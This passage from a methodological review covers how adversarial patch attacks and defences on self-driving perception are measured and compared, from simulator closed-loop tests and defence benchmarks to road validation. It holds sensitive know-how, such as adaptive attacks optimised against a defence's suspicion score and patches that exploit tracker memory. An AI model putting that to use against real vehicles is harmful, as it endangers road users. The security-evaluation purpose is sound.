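With ten runs per row, violations rose from 0 to 43 out of 60 runs. The size weighting alone raised the average violation rate to 20%, the distance limit alone raised it to 28%, and using both raised it to about 72%. The 10% result also needed an extra adjustment to the patch. The table includes only settings in which the car reliably stopped for a clean sign, so it omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph.

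This is strong evidence that the original attacks were aimed at the wrong measure. It also reverses the speed pattern in PASS. ShapeShifter hid the sign at close range and succeeded only at 10 mph, while the SysAdv signs generally worked better as the car went faster, so neither low nor high speed is safe in general. A fast car has to start braking farther away, where the sign is small and the redesigned patch is most effective.

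Whether the original attacks failed also depended on how hard the car could brake. Wang and colleagues repeated the FTE test with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, using two braking limits and three trackers, which dropped a sign after 5, 6 or 40 missed frames. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the original attack never caused a violation with any of the trackers. With gentle braking at 3.4 m/s², violations occurred in 50% of runs with the 5-frame limit, 20% with the 6-frame limit and about 40% with the 40-frame limit, so keeping a sign through more missed frames gave no consistent protection. The study lists no clean-sign runs for these settings, so the attack may not have caused all of the violations. A car braking this gently from 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and between 35 and 40 metres the detector found even a clean sign in only about a quarter of frames.

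At least one published attack did succeed at the system level. In the same study, an existing adversarial T-shirt led the car to hit the pedestrian in 42 of 90 runs. Redesigning it with SysAdv raised the number to 74. The study had no control with ordinary clothes, and the YOLOv2 results at 30 and 35 mph are especially doubtful because the study had excluded that detector at those speeds from its stop-sign comparison. But the original T-shirt also led to collisions in 80% of runs with YOLOv3 and 60% with YOLOv5 at 35 mph, which suggests that attacks designed for a detector can affect driving.

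SysAdv does not show how often such attacks would work on a real road. The attacker had full access to the detector, and the detection rates came from videos filmed on sunny days. The simulation also dropped detections independently in each frame. Real misses probably come in longer runs because consecutive images are similar, and longer runs would defeat a tracker more easily. The simulated violation rates could therefore be too low or too high.

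### Later attacks on the whole system

Some later attacks exploit the tracker's memory. *ControlLoc* (2024) presents a hijacking attack in which a printed patch targets detection and tracking together to give a tracked vehicle a false position. A parked car can then seem to be in the lane, or a car ahead can seem to have left it. In tests on complete driving systems, the average rate of collisions and unnecessary emergency stops was 81.3%. Separate rates would be more useful, since collisions and unnecessary stops are very different failures.

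Other attacks create a sign that isn't there. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested fake stop signs in PASS and counted the runs in which the car stopped. Here a higher stopping rate means a more successful attack, the reverse of attacks that hide a sign. The new attack worked from as far as 30 metres, compared with about 15 for SIB, and the study attributes its stronger effect on driving mainly to this range. At 30 mph, a car braking gently at 3.4 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop, so one that first recognises the sign at 15 metres can't stop normally before reaching it.

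A test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) has the opposite problem. A car approached a pedestrian with a printed patch at about 7 km/h, and the detector continuously missed the person for more than two seconds, from 4 metres away until the collision. At 30 mph, a car covers 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and should have braked before getting that close, so the result gives little indication of what the patch would do at normal city speeds.

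*RACF* (2026), a study of a small autonomous car, times its stop-sign attack more carefully, starting it only after the detector has reliably found the sign. A miss on a clean sign therefore cannot count as a success. The attack lasts a random 0.5 to 3 seconds around the braking phase, and the researchers record whether the car stops and how much braking is delayed. But they treat the attack as effective only when the patch covers at least 90% of the sign. A blank sheet of that size might hide the sign just as well, so the test should include a blank sheet as a control.

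An attack can also have a 100% success rate while most driving remains collision-free. In one driving log in *Off the Rails*, a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against all four planners, but the actual collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third.

Driving measures need a clean baseline, as detection measures do. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that explain their decisions in text, and successful attacks added about three or four collisions. The effect on off-road driving was less clear because the models often left the road even without an attack. Sometimes an attack replaced one failure with another, which could reduce the count for one kind of incident.

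### Which measures to report together

To explain why an attack worked or failed, a study needs measurements from each stage of the driving system. For a stop-sign attack, the researcher can record these for every run:

| Stage | What to report |
|---|---|
| Detector | Miss rate at each distance, with and without the attack; longest run of misses and where it began |
| Tracker | Where it created and deleted the track; how many missed frames it allows |
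| Planner and controller | Where braking began; delay compared with the clean run; braking limit |
| Whole vehicle | Stopping rate, violation rate and distance, collisions, lane departures and route completion |

Suppose that two patches both have a violation rate of 0%. With the first, the detector keeps finding the sign, so the patch has failed. With the second, the detector loses the sign at 12 metres, and the car stops only because its tracker still has the sign on record. The second patch might succeed against a car whose tracker drops undetected objects sooner, but the violation rate alone can't reveal this. In an end-to-end agent without a tracker, the network's output and the final command can be used to find where an attack failed. Wong and colleagues used them to discover that agents' rules had blocked their steering patches.

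An overall driving score is still useful for comparing agents over long routes. A study that reports one should name the leaderboard version and publish route completion and the number of infractions of each type, so that other groups can recalculate the score with a different formula.

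## Comparing defences and ranking results fairly

A defence is a change to a driving system meant to limit the harm an attack can do. Some defences detect an attack so that the car can slow down or stop relying on the camera. Others mask it by blanking out or smoothing the suspicious part of the image before the perception model processes it. The measures used for attacks also work for defences, but a defence can easily look better than it is because its designers usually choose the attacks it is tested against.

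### What has to stay the same

Two defences can be compared fairly only if they face the same attacks at the same strength, on the same images or, in a closed-loop test, the same routes. They also need to protect the same model, since some models are much easier to fool than others. The attacker must have the same level of knowledge about each defence. A patch optimised against the detector alone is a weaker test than one optimised against the detector and its defence together, so stopping the first kind is little evidence that a defence can stop the second.

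Tuning is harder to equalise. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images of people and everyday scenes with 94 types of patch. Training existing defences on part of this collection raised average precision by 15.09%. A defence trained on a benchmark's own patches therefore has an advantage over one used as published, and a ranking that mixes the two partly reflects access to the training data.

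Computing time can rule out an otherwise effective defence. A car that processes 20 frames per second has 50 milliseconds for each image. In the same benchmark, SAC took 44 milliseconds per image and Z-Mask took 417, during which a car at 30 mph travels 5.6 metres. PAD, one of the three most effective defences, took about 30 seconds, during which the car would travel 400 metres. Many papers don't report such delays clearly. Of the nine driving defences that Shen and colleagues reviewed in 2022, four had a negligible delay, one couldn't keep up with the sensors, and the papers on the other four gave too little information to judge.

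A comparison must also report the cost on clean input, because most cars will never meet an adversarial patch. If a defence lowers the clean score by $c$ and raises the score under attack by $g$, it improves the average only when the share of drives with an attack exceeds

$$q=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

A defence that loses 2 points on clean drives and gains 40 under attack breaks even when about 4.8% of drives are attacked. A carmaker might reasonably accept that loss to prevent rare but serious crashes, but it needs both numbers to decide.

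### Matched images in CARLA-GeAR

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that holds the images constant. The tool generates labelled CARLA datasets for four vision tasks: classifying every pixel (semantic segmentation), drawing boxes around objects, estimating depth from one camera, and locating objects in 3D with a pair of cameras. The group tested seven networks across these tasks.

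Nine of the ten attack situations use roadside billboards, three of them with two patches, and the tenth puts a patch on the back of a truck ahead of the car. For each situation, the tool places the car at varying distances, adds random traffic and saves the camera images. The researchers optimised each patch using 100 images without a patch and full access to its target network, then used CARLA to render it on the billboard or truck.

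For each situation, CARLA-GeAR provides three matching test sets of 50 images that share a seed. One set has the optimised patch, one has a random patch, and one has no patch. The project page calls the last two "clones" of the first. Reusing a seed may not reproduce a simulation exactly, but CARLA-GeAR also provides the finished images, so anyone who downloads them gets exactly the same test.

The tests used clear weather at noon. In earlier trials with five mild weather settings and three billboards, the weather made little difference to the attacks. The researchers left out night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained for them.

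### Where detection collapsed

Three of the four defences (Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron) can detect a patch, by looking for unusually strong activity inside the network. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the probability that a defence rates a random attacked image as more likely to be attacked than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the defence tends to rate the clean images as more likely to be attacked. The table shows each defence's average score over the ten situations, calculated from the results in the tool's preprint, *A Dataset Generator for a Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness* (2022).

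| Network and task | Z-Mask | FPDA | HyperNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet, segmentation | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| BiSeNet, segmentation | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Faster R-CNN, object detection | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| RetinaNet, object detection | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| AdaBins, depth | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GLPDepth, depth | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Stereo R-CNN, 3D detection | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
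| All seven | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Nesti and colleagues call Z-Mask the most consistent detector overall, but its lead over HyperNeuron is small and comes from results on the two object detectors. With 50 images in each set, an attack detector that guesses could score from about 0.39 to 0.61 by chance, if the images were independent. Small differences in a single situation are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

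The averages hide some complete failures. The researchers single out surprisingly poor detection on two billboards (numbers 8 and 9) and the truck. On the truck, no defence scored above 0.63 for any non-segmentation network. This may be fairly harmless, because most of the truck patches barely affected the networks, and these defences have little to detect when a patch changes little inside a network.

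Billboard 8 is more worrying because its patch increased the error of AdaBins by 8.5 metres, yet the three defences scored only 0.21 to 0.29. They usually ranked the attacked images as less suspicious than the clean ones. The same happened on billboards 1 and 5, which are not on the researchers' list. In the preprint's figures, billboard 1 has the lowest average of all ten situations.

Even the high scores show only that a detector can distinguish images with an adversarial patch from images with no patch. A detector that raised an alarm at any brightly coloured billboard could score well and then stop the car for ordinary advertisements. The test sets with random patches could reveal this problem, so a comparison should also report AUROC against them.

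### When masking made things worse

Z-Mask can also cover the area it flags as suspicious. LGS, the fourth defence, instead smooths areas with a lot of fine detail, on the assumption that adversarial patches depend on it. The next table gives the preprint's masking results, averaged over the ten situations. The last three columns give the change from the clean, undefended score when the optimised patch is present. A decrease is bad except for the depth networks, where the score is an error in metres and an increase is bad.

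| Network | Clean score | Attack, no defence | Attack, Z-Mask | Attack, LGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 32.8 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| BiSeNet | 25.5 | −5.9 | −3.5 | −5.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| RetinaNet | 20.7 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| AdaBins | 14.7 m | +6.5 m | +2.1 m | +6.4 m |
| GLPDepth | 12.8 m | +5.0 m | +4.4 m | +4.7 m |
| Stereo R-CNN | 51.9 | −8.5 | −8.7 | −10.6 |

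Z-Mask clearly helped AdaBins and BiSeNet, while LGS helped little in any case. In several situations, the defence lowered the score more than the attack did. The patch on billboard 1 improved DDRNet's score by 0.65 points, but Z-Mask turned this into a loss of 2.31 points. On the truck, the patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's score by only 0.11 points, but the loss grew to 8.23 points with Z-Mask and 9.12 with LGS. On billboard 3, LGS increased Stereo R-CNN's loss from 11.56 points to 27.77.

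A defence can also mask a patch well without detecting it reliably. On billboard 8, Z-Mask's detection score for AdaBins was only 0.29, but its mask cut the added error from 8.5 metres to 1.3. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A detection score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how the protected network performs.

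The preprint's clean-input figures need some caution because the table probably contains a copying error. For the five networks outside segmentation, the performance losses from Z-Mask and LGS agree to two decimal places in all 50 combinations of network and situation, which is unlikely for two such different methods. The segmentation figures differ. On clean images, Z-Mask never lowered DDRNet's score by more than 0.35 points, while LGS lowered it by up to 3.28. With BiSeNet, however, Z-Mask lowered the score by 4.76 points on billboard 9.

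The results for the two object detectors are doubtful for another reason. The patches barely changed the detectors' mAP, but Nesti and colleagues could always see the patches' effect in the images, and Z-Mask covered the patches fairly accurately. The researchers suspect that CARLA's labels are too detailed, since they include objects that are partly hidden or that a network trained on real photographs would not report. The clean scores were also only about 20 out of 100, which left little room for an attack to lower them. The researchers concluded that a proper benchmark needs better measures, perhaps limited to the most relevant kinds of object.

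The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. Z-Mask generally did better than LGS in CARLA-GeAR, but LGS beat Z-Mask on all 11 detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested, including Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, which are in both studies. In their tests with Faster R-CNN, average precision for people under attack was 80.55 with LGS and 62.25 with Z-Mask. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark put the patches on the people to be detected, whereas CARLA-GeAR put them on billboards and scored the whole scene. Both rankings are valid, but they don't show which defence is better in general.

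Ranking defences by their averages also favours those with a serious weakness. Across the hiding attacks and detectors in the 2025 benchmark, Z-Mask had a mean average precision of 56.71 and a minimum of 6.43, while NutNet had a mean of 76.53 and a minimum of 55.79. The minimum matters at least as much as the mean because an attacker who knows which defence a car uses can choose the patch that works best against it.

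### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence

Nesti and colleagues designed CARLA-GeAR's patches to fool the networks, without accounting for any defence. They left out defence-aware attacks because they were presenting a tool for generating datasets, although they note that the tool could support such attacks. Their results are therefore an upper limit on how well the defences would perform against an attacker who takes them into account.

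This follows from how a benchmark is built. Let $\Delta$ be all the patches an attacker could make, $A$ the smaller set in the benchmark, and $P(\delta)$ the performance of the defended system against patch $\delta$. Then

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}P(\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\delta\in A}P(\delta)$$

A defence that stops 95 of 100 published patches has a 95% success rate in the benchmark, but an attacker who can try all 100 will use one of the other five. Adding patches to the benchmark can only lower a defence's worst result or leave it unchanged.

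An adaptive attack goes further by including the defence in the optimisation. If $E(\delta)$ is the network's error and $S(\delta)$ the defence's suspicion score, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\;\left[E(\delta)-\lambda S(\delta)\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much error the attacker will give up to avoid an alarm. Against Z-Mask, the second term would penalise strong activity inside the network. Against LGS, the attacker could favour broad, smooth shapes over fine detail. Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks could bypass existing defences to a substantial degree. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share.

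Such tests were rare in research on autonomous driving. Of the eight defence papers in the 2022 survey, only three included any form of adaptive attack. One group applied existing attacks to its own defence model. Another attacked the camera and LiDAR at the same time to see whether a check for disagreement between them still worked. A third designed attacks against the assumption behind its defence, that a real object blocks the laser beams in a particular way. All three groups reported that their defences withstood the attacks.

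That record offers only limited reassurance, because each group tested its own defence and had little reason to keep looking for weaknesses. The first test was also fairly weak, since it used existing attacks that were not designed for the new defence. An independent group with time and a reason to break the defence would provide better evidence.

A defence can fail even when the attack stays the same. Liu and colleagues at Intel and MITRE tested a background-removal defence that worked with a fixed camera but largely failed once the camera moved slightly. A camera on a moving car never has a static background, so the fixed-camera test would have been badly misleading about how well the defence works in driving.

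The same researchers examined a defence that looks for unnatural colours and fine detail. It had been trained on low-resolution images and found the patch at that resolution. On a high-resolution image, one of its checks pointed to the wrong place and another flagged many harmless areas. Both demonstrations use example images and give no success rates, so they show that these defences can fail but not how often. They also suggest an easy first test to run before designing any new attack, which is to vary whatever the defence relies on staying constant.

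### A detector trained on three attacks

Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a detector for the three attacks they used on TransFuser and InterFuser. The table gives the agents' closed-loop driving scores under each attack at its strongest setting, compared with clean scores of 100 and 74.2.

| Attack | Frames attacked | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Every frame | 0.13 | 1.5 |
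| Blur | Every 4th | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur | Every 11th | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| False objects | Every frame | 5.4 | 50.0 |
| False objects | Every 4th | 21.6 | 35.0 |
| False objects | Every 11th | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference | Every frame | 0.26 | 60.0 |
| Interference | Every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference | Every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

InterFuser scored higher than TransFuser in seven of the nine rows, but the order can change with the timing of the attack. With interference on every fourth frame, TransFuser seems unaffected and InterFuser seems to fail almost completely. With interference on every eleventh frame, the result is nearly the reverse. Each score seems to come from a single run, so a ranking based on one of these rows could easily be due to chance.

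The AD² detector compares images from three overlapping cameras with one another and with those from the previous time step, because an attack may disturb details that should agree. It then labels the current images as normal, blurred, affected by interference or containing false objects.

The researchers trained the detector on 11,210 pairs of consecutive images from one route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It labelled every test pair correctly. CyberDet, an existing detector, scored 98.1%. A simple measure of image sharpness scored 58.5%, and two general methods for spotting unusual images scored about 40%. Labelling every pair normal would also score about 40%, because 40% of the test pairs were normal.

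The comparison with the two general methods is not quite fair, because they are meant to recognise unusual images without learning what each attack looks like. CyberDet is the more useful comparison. AD² is about 20 times smaller than CyberDet and takes 0.16 milliseconds per decision instead of 0.26, but the difference in speed hardly matters when the camera produces an image every 50 milliseconds.

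AD² was tested on a new route but with the same three attacks used in training, so its perfect score does not show whether it would detect a fourth. One of the general methods in the study could partly separate blurred images from normal ones, but the other two attacks looked much like normal driving. This hints that AD² might miss a new attack, but it is only indirect evidence because it comes from a different method. A direct test would be to train AD² on two of the attacks and check whether it detects the third, repeating this with each attack held out in turn.

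The absence of false alarms in the 1,780 normal pairs also does not rule out frequent false alarms during driving. Even if the pairs were independent, a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.17% per decision could produce this result, and at 20 decisions per second that rate would mean about two false alarms a minute. The researchers suggest that an alarm could make the car stop safely or switch to a backup controller, but they leave this to future work. They therefore have no driving score for a car protected by AD², and no evidence yet on whether the detector would have prevented the crashes.

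Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attackers did not know about the AD² detector. They argue that adapting the attacks would require very precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would make difficult. That is plausible for blur and interference, but it does not apply to the false objects, which the researchers added by digitally editing the image. An attacker who can edit the image could optimise the pixels against the detector as well.

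### Released datasets, contests and leaderboards

Groups can share a test by releasing the data, holding a contest or maintaining a leaderboard. Released datasets are the easiest to use. CARLA-GeAR's images need no simulator, and a new defence can run on all of them quickly. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* goes further by publishing reference scores for a shared CARLA dataset, with separate development and test sets. Its tables show results for clean and attacked images side by side, including missed and falsely detected objects, and list the software version used for each set.

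Saved images allow only open-loop tests, however, so a dataset rarely shows how a defence affects driving. Researchers may also alter the data before using it. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes tests based on CARLA-GeAR's fifth billboard, but with different objects placed at random in the scene. This is a sensible use of the generator and shows that other groups have adopted it, but the results can't go in the same table as the original ones.

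Contests make it easier to test the whole car against motivated attackers. In the 2020 and 2021 AutoDriving contests, Hu and colleagues scored teams by what the car did, so the truck patch failed the challenge despite a success rate of over 60% against the detector. The few teams that caused a crash were in effect designing adaptive attacks against the tracker.

The other challenges included forged sensor data and attacks on sensor fusion. A contest ends after a few days, and a defence published the next year cannot be scored unless the organisers keep the system running. Organisers may also be unable to hold a contest at all. CARLA's page for its driving challenge includes a notice that the event would not take place.

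A leaderboard accepts new entries over a longer period and can run them all on the same computers. The CARLA Leaderboard is free to enter because sponsors cover the cost. It runs every agent on the same type of cloud machine, so computing times are also comparable. However, it ranks agents by how well they drive and has no track for adversarial attacks.

The attack-and-defence leaderboard that Wong and colleagues proposed in 2025 would fill that gap. They point to an existing CARLA leaderboard that compares agents on bias and environmental impact as a sign that the simulator can support other kinds of ranking. Nesti and colleagues had also named a leaderboard as a long-term goal in 2024. As of December 2026, neither group's leaderboard appears to have opened.

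The work involved may be part of the reason. If ten attacks face ten defended agents on 20 routes, with five runs each, the organisers need 10,000 attacked runs, plus 1,000 clean ones. At five minutes per run, that is 38 days of computing on one machine. Every new defence adds 1,100 runs. A proper adaptive test would also need a new attack for each defence, which no automatic system can reliably produce.

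### Overfitting to a public test

Once a test is public and people care about the ranking, they start to fit their systems to it. Some of this happens without any intention to cheat. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and chance moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The team would naturally report the best score, which would on average be 5.6 points above the agent's true level. The CARLA Leaderboard allows 20 submissions a month, and the best of 240 over a year would be about 8.4 points too high.

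Teams can also exploit the scoring rule, as when entrants to the CARLA Leaderboard ended routes early to avoid further penalties. Similarly, if a benchmark for defences counts only collisions, an agent that stops whenever it detects anything unusual will look very secure. Measuring route completion and testing the agent without attacks would reveal the problem.

Organisers usually keep some scenarios hidden or replace them regularly, so that teams can't tune their agents to details such as the shadows at a particular junction. If the organisers then run the chosen version once on fresh routes, any luck in its earlier runs doesn't carry over to the new score. Limiting submissions also helps, since teams learn a little about the hidden test from every score.

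Hiding the routes does not fix a bad scoring rule, because an agent can still gain by stopping early without knowing anything about the road ahead. New scenarios also need to differ enough from the old ones. CARLA-GeAR can generate new images from a new seed, but they show the same billboards in the same town, so a defence fitted to those places would keep much of its advantage. Results on new scenarios also cannot be compared with older results unless the organisers have kept working copies of earlier entries and can rerun them.

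Keeping a defence secret would weaken an attack leaderboard, because attackers who can't see the defence can't adapt to it properly, and the defence's score would again be too high. Defenders could instead submit their final code first, and the organisers could publish it and give attackers several weeks to respond. Attackers would also need images of the place where their patch will appear. The organisers could provide these and keep the traffic, the weather and the car's exact approach hidden until the scored runs.

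## Checking simulator results against real vehicles

A leaderboard run entirely in CARLA could compare attacks fairly and still rank them differently from how tests on real roads would. If a patch stops a simulated car but not a real one, the difference has at least six possible causes, and comparing the two outcomes does not show which one is responsible.

### Where a simulated test and a road test differ

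Simulated materials are simpler than real ones. A real stop sign is retroreflective, which means it sends headlight beams back towards the car, so a paper sticker on it could look much darker at night than it does in a simulator. Printing also changes an adversarial pattern, because ink can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. The camera then adjusts its exposure, blurs moving objects, adds noise and compresses the picture. A simulator can imitate these steps only if someone has measured them on that camera.

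A simple simulated LiDAR calculates where each beam first hits a surface and reports that point. A real sensor often gets no usable return from a dark, wet or steeply angled surface, so a real scan of an object can contain fewer points than a simulated one.

Two cars with identical perception may still stop in different places. A car braking from 25 mph at 3.4 m/s² needs 18.4 metres to stop, and one braking at 3.0 m/s² needs 20.8 metres. A 0.2-second delay in brake response adds another 2.2 metres. Differences of this size could determine whether a car crosses a stop line.

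The last cause is the driving software, since a commercial car may have a tracker, a map or a memory for signs that an open research agent lacks. Each cause needs its own test:

| Possible cause | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Rendering and materials | Photograph the real sign from measured positions, render the same views, and run one detector on both sets |
| Printed colour | Print a colour chart beside the patch and measure how far each colour differs from the file |
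| Camera processing | Film a still scene with the car's camera and compare the raw sensor data with the images that reach the detector |
| LiDAR physics | Scan the same object at the same distances and count the returns |
| Vehicle dynamics | Send the real and simulated cars the same braking command, with perception switched off |
| Driving software | Run the same version of the same program in both cars |

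### The PASS fidelity test

Shen and colleagues compared PASS's results with those from a real road for one attack, the ShapeShifter stop sign. They printed the pattern, fixed it over a portable stop sign and reserved a dead-end road. A car approached from 300 feet (91 metres) at 10 mph while an iPhone 11 on the windscreen filmed the sign. They recorded 20 drives with the sign in different positions, but only one in the simulator, because simulated results were "generally quite stable".

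They then ran the detector on every frame and compared its confidence that it saw a stop sign. Their measure was Pearson's correlation, which for simulated confidences $x_i$ and real ones $y_i$ is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

The mean over the 20 drives was 0.75, with values ranging from 0.62 to 0.80. All 20 were statistically significant. Shen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as strong and concluded that the simulator was faithful enough for this kind of attack.

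The formula subtracts each drive's average, so a constant difference between the two drives does not affect the result. In this invented example, the detector reports a sign when its confidence reaches 0.3, the threshold PASS used for this attack.

| Distance to the sign | Confidence in the simulator | Confidence on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 20 m | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 15 m | 0.15 | 0.55 |
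| 10 m | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 m | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The correlation is 1, but the simulated detector never reports the sign and the real one always does, so the attack works only in the simulator. Shen and colleagues do not report the average difference in confidence or the number of frames in which the two detectors disagreed. Either figure would have revealed such an error.

The significance tests add little evidence. A 20-second drive gives about 410 frames at 20 frames per second, and even a correlation of 0.10 would be significant with that many independent points. The frames aren't independent, though, because neighbouring ones are nearly identical. Some correlation would probably appear with any sign, because a sign looks bigger as the car gets closer, both in simulation and on the road. Correlating the road drives with a simulated drive past an ordinary stop sign would have been a useful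 control.

Another result in the same paper is better evidence, though it gets less attention. The group placed the ShapeShifter sign at the 15 combinations of distance and angle used in the original study, and the simulator reproduced the original outcome at 14 of them. This test compares successes and failures, so a constant error in confidence would show up as mismatched outcomes.

Both checks involve a camera viewing one pattern that covers a whole sign. They don't test how well the simulator reproduces reflections on a painted car, a laser beam hitting an odd-shaped obstacle, or a sticker at night. The driving software also didn't control the car in the road test, so the test can't confirm PASS's results on which cars ran the sign.

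### Detectors trained on real photographs

A broader objection is that most detectors are trained on real photographs, and CARLA's images look different. Nesti and colleagues, who built CARLA-GeAR, chose CARLA's most realistic town, yet they write that "there is a clear domain shift" between its images and common datasets of real images. They say this raises concerns about whether their results apply to the real world.

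They reduced the problem for three of their seven networks by updating the batch normalisation. This is a step inside a network that rescales each value $x$ with a stored mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\hat x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The stored values normally come from the training photographs, but Nesti and colleagues recalculated them from 100 CARLA images without billboards. This adapts the network to CARLA's typical brightness and contrast without changing its learned weights.

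*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a stronger remedy. Freely available YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 detectors performed worse on CARLA images, so the researchers trained both on CARLA data before attacking them. This is sensible because attacking a detector that already misses most cars would prove little. But the attack is then tested on a detector that no real car would use, and its success rate may not apply to the original detectors.

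Shen and colleagues reply that a practical attack should also work in simulated surroundings. This is reasonable if someone claims that a patch works on any street. But an attacker may need only one street, and can tune the patch to its light and viewing angles. A patch that works on that street is dangerous there even if it fails everywhere in CARLA.

The evidence that attacks survive such changes is also mixed. The patches that Xu and colleagues made without CARLA's images did little damage in CARLA, but that is little evidence of how strong they would be elsewhere. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a study of robots that follow instructions using a camera, found that attacks were clearly weaker in physical scenes than in simulation. The researchers attribute this to clutter, noise, motion blur and distorted perspective. Their patches still transferred to real robots, causing failures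 in three informal trials.

The reply is also weak because it covers only attacks that fail in the simulator. An attack that succeeds there may have exploited something artificial about the simulation.

### MetAdv and real vehicles in the loop

Replacing parts of the simulation with real equipment can narrow the gap. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-layer platform, built on CARLA 0.9.15, that does this. The top layer gives users one programming interface for attacks and evaluation. The middle layer runs the simulation, including the scenario, sensors and vehicles. The bottom layer passes the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles.

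A study using MetAdv can move through three stages. Software-in-the-loop testing is ordinary simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds a physical driving cockpit where a person can intervene. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing adds an actual vehicle. MetAdv supports two small laboratory robots, the driving systems Apollo and OpenPilot, and commercial cars from Tesla, Xiaomi, XPeng and Luxeed.

The platform has 23 digital attacks and 10 physical ones, including the FCA and DAS car camouflages. It also uses a language model to generate a road user whose behaviour endangers the car, then adds other vehicles to make a collision more likely. During a test, it can record the driver's brain activity, eye movements and takeovers. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing driving systems by how often drivers take over, but a nervous driver will take over sooner than a calm one, so the same drivers would have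 to test every system.

*MetAdv*, a three-page demonstration paper, reports no measurement of agreement between simulation and road, such as how many attacks that worked in CARLA also worked on one of the cars. No later publication appears to have reported one as of December 2026. Connecting a simulator to a vehicle makes the measurement possible, but someone still has to run the same attacks in both and publish the results, including the failures.

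### Attacks on small robot cars

In March 2026, Nguyen, Lee and Husain published hardware measurements in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. They used two small research robots, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, but reported measurements only from the Yahboom. A network used the lower half of each camera image to predict the point on the road to steer towards. The robots normally drove at 1 to 2 metres per second.

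The researchers ran each attack ten times and also did ten runs without any attack. Every run lasted 13 seconds, and the attack runs had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The researchers measured how far the steering command moved from its normal average and how much the frame rate fell.

| Attack | Steering deviation (mean ± standard deviation) | Fall in frame rate |
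|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – |
| Random noise added to the image | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 1.2% |
| FGSM (one optimisation step) | 0.272 ± 0.113 | 21.1% |
| PGD (ten optimisation steps) | 0.419 ± 0.163 | 68.5% |
| False lane lines projected on the road | 0.274 ± 0.125 | −4.0% |
| Steering command overwritten | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 0.3% |
| Camera frames dropped | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 74.8% |

Only the projected lane lines were a physical attack, involving real light and a real lens. They made the steering deviate from normal about 15 times as much as it did in runs without an attack. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.226 to 0.322, is too narrow for ten runs with this much variation. The correct interval would be roughly 0.185 to 0.363, which is still far above the normal value.

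The digital results need more care. PGD slowed the robot drastically because the robot's computer had to calculate the attack while driving, and a printed pattern wouldn't cause that delay. The stated limit on FGSM and PGD also let each colour value change by about 57 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is plainly visible. PGD started from a random point within that limit, and its ten small steps could move a value by only about 6. Most of the change to the image was therefore random noise, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this noise from that of the optimisation or the delay.

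The researchers did not measure the robot's actual path, lane departures or collisions, and they did not run a matching simulation. The study shows that these attacks can disturb a physical robot's steering, but it does not test whether CARLA would have predicted the size of the effect.

### Attacks on commercial cars

Simulator results are hardest to check against commercial systems, because researchers can't install the same software in a simulator. In an early success, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) consistently misled one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions. However, success on one car doesn't show that an attack will work on others. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested three attacks, including one that had previously worked against a commercial vehicle, and that attack failed on all four of the commercial vehicles they used.

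The researchers ran these tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and measured the light levels. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The researchers judged the result by whether the dashboard displayed the sign when it should, and ran each test three times. A combination that failed all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence. But 28 combinations failed every time, for a total of 84 failed runs.

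Both successes were against the same car and only with stop signs. Its recognition of speed-limit signs was unaffected.

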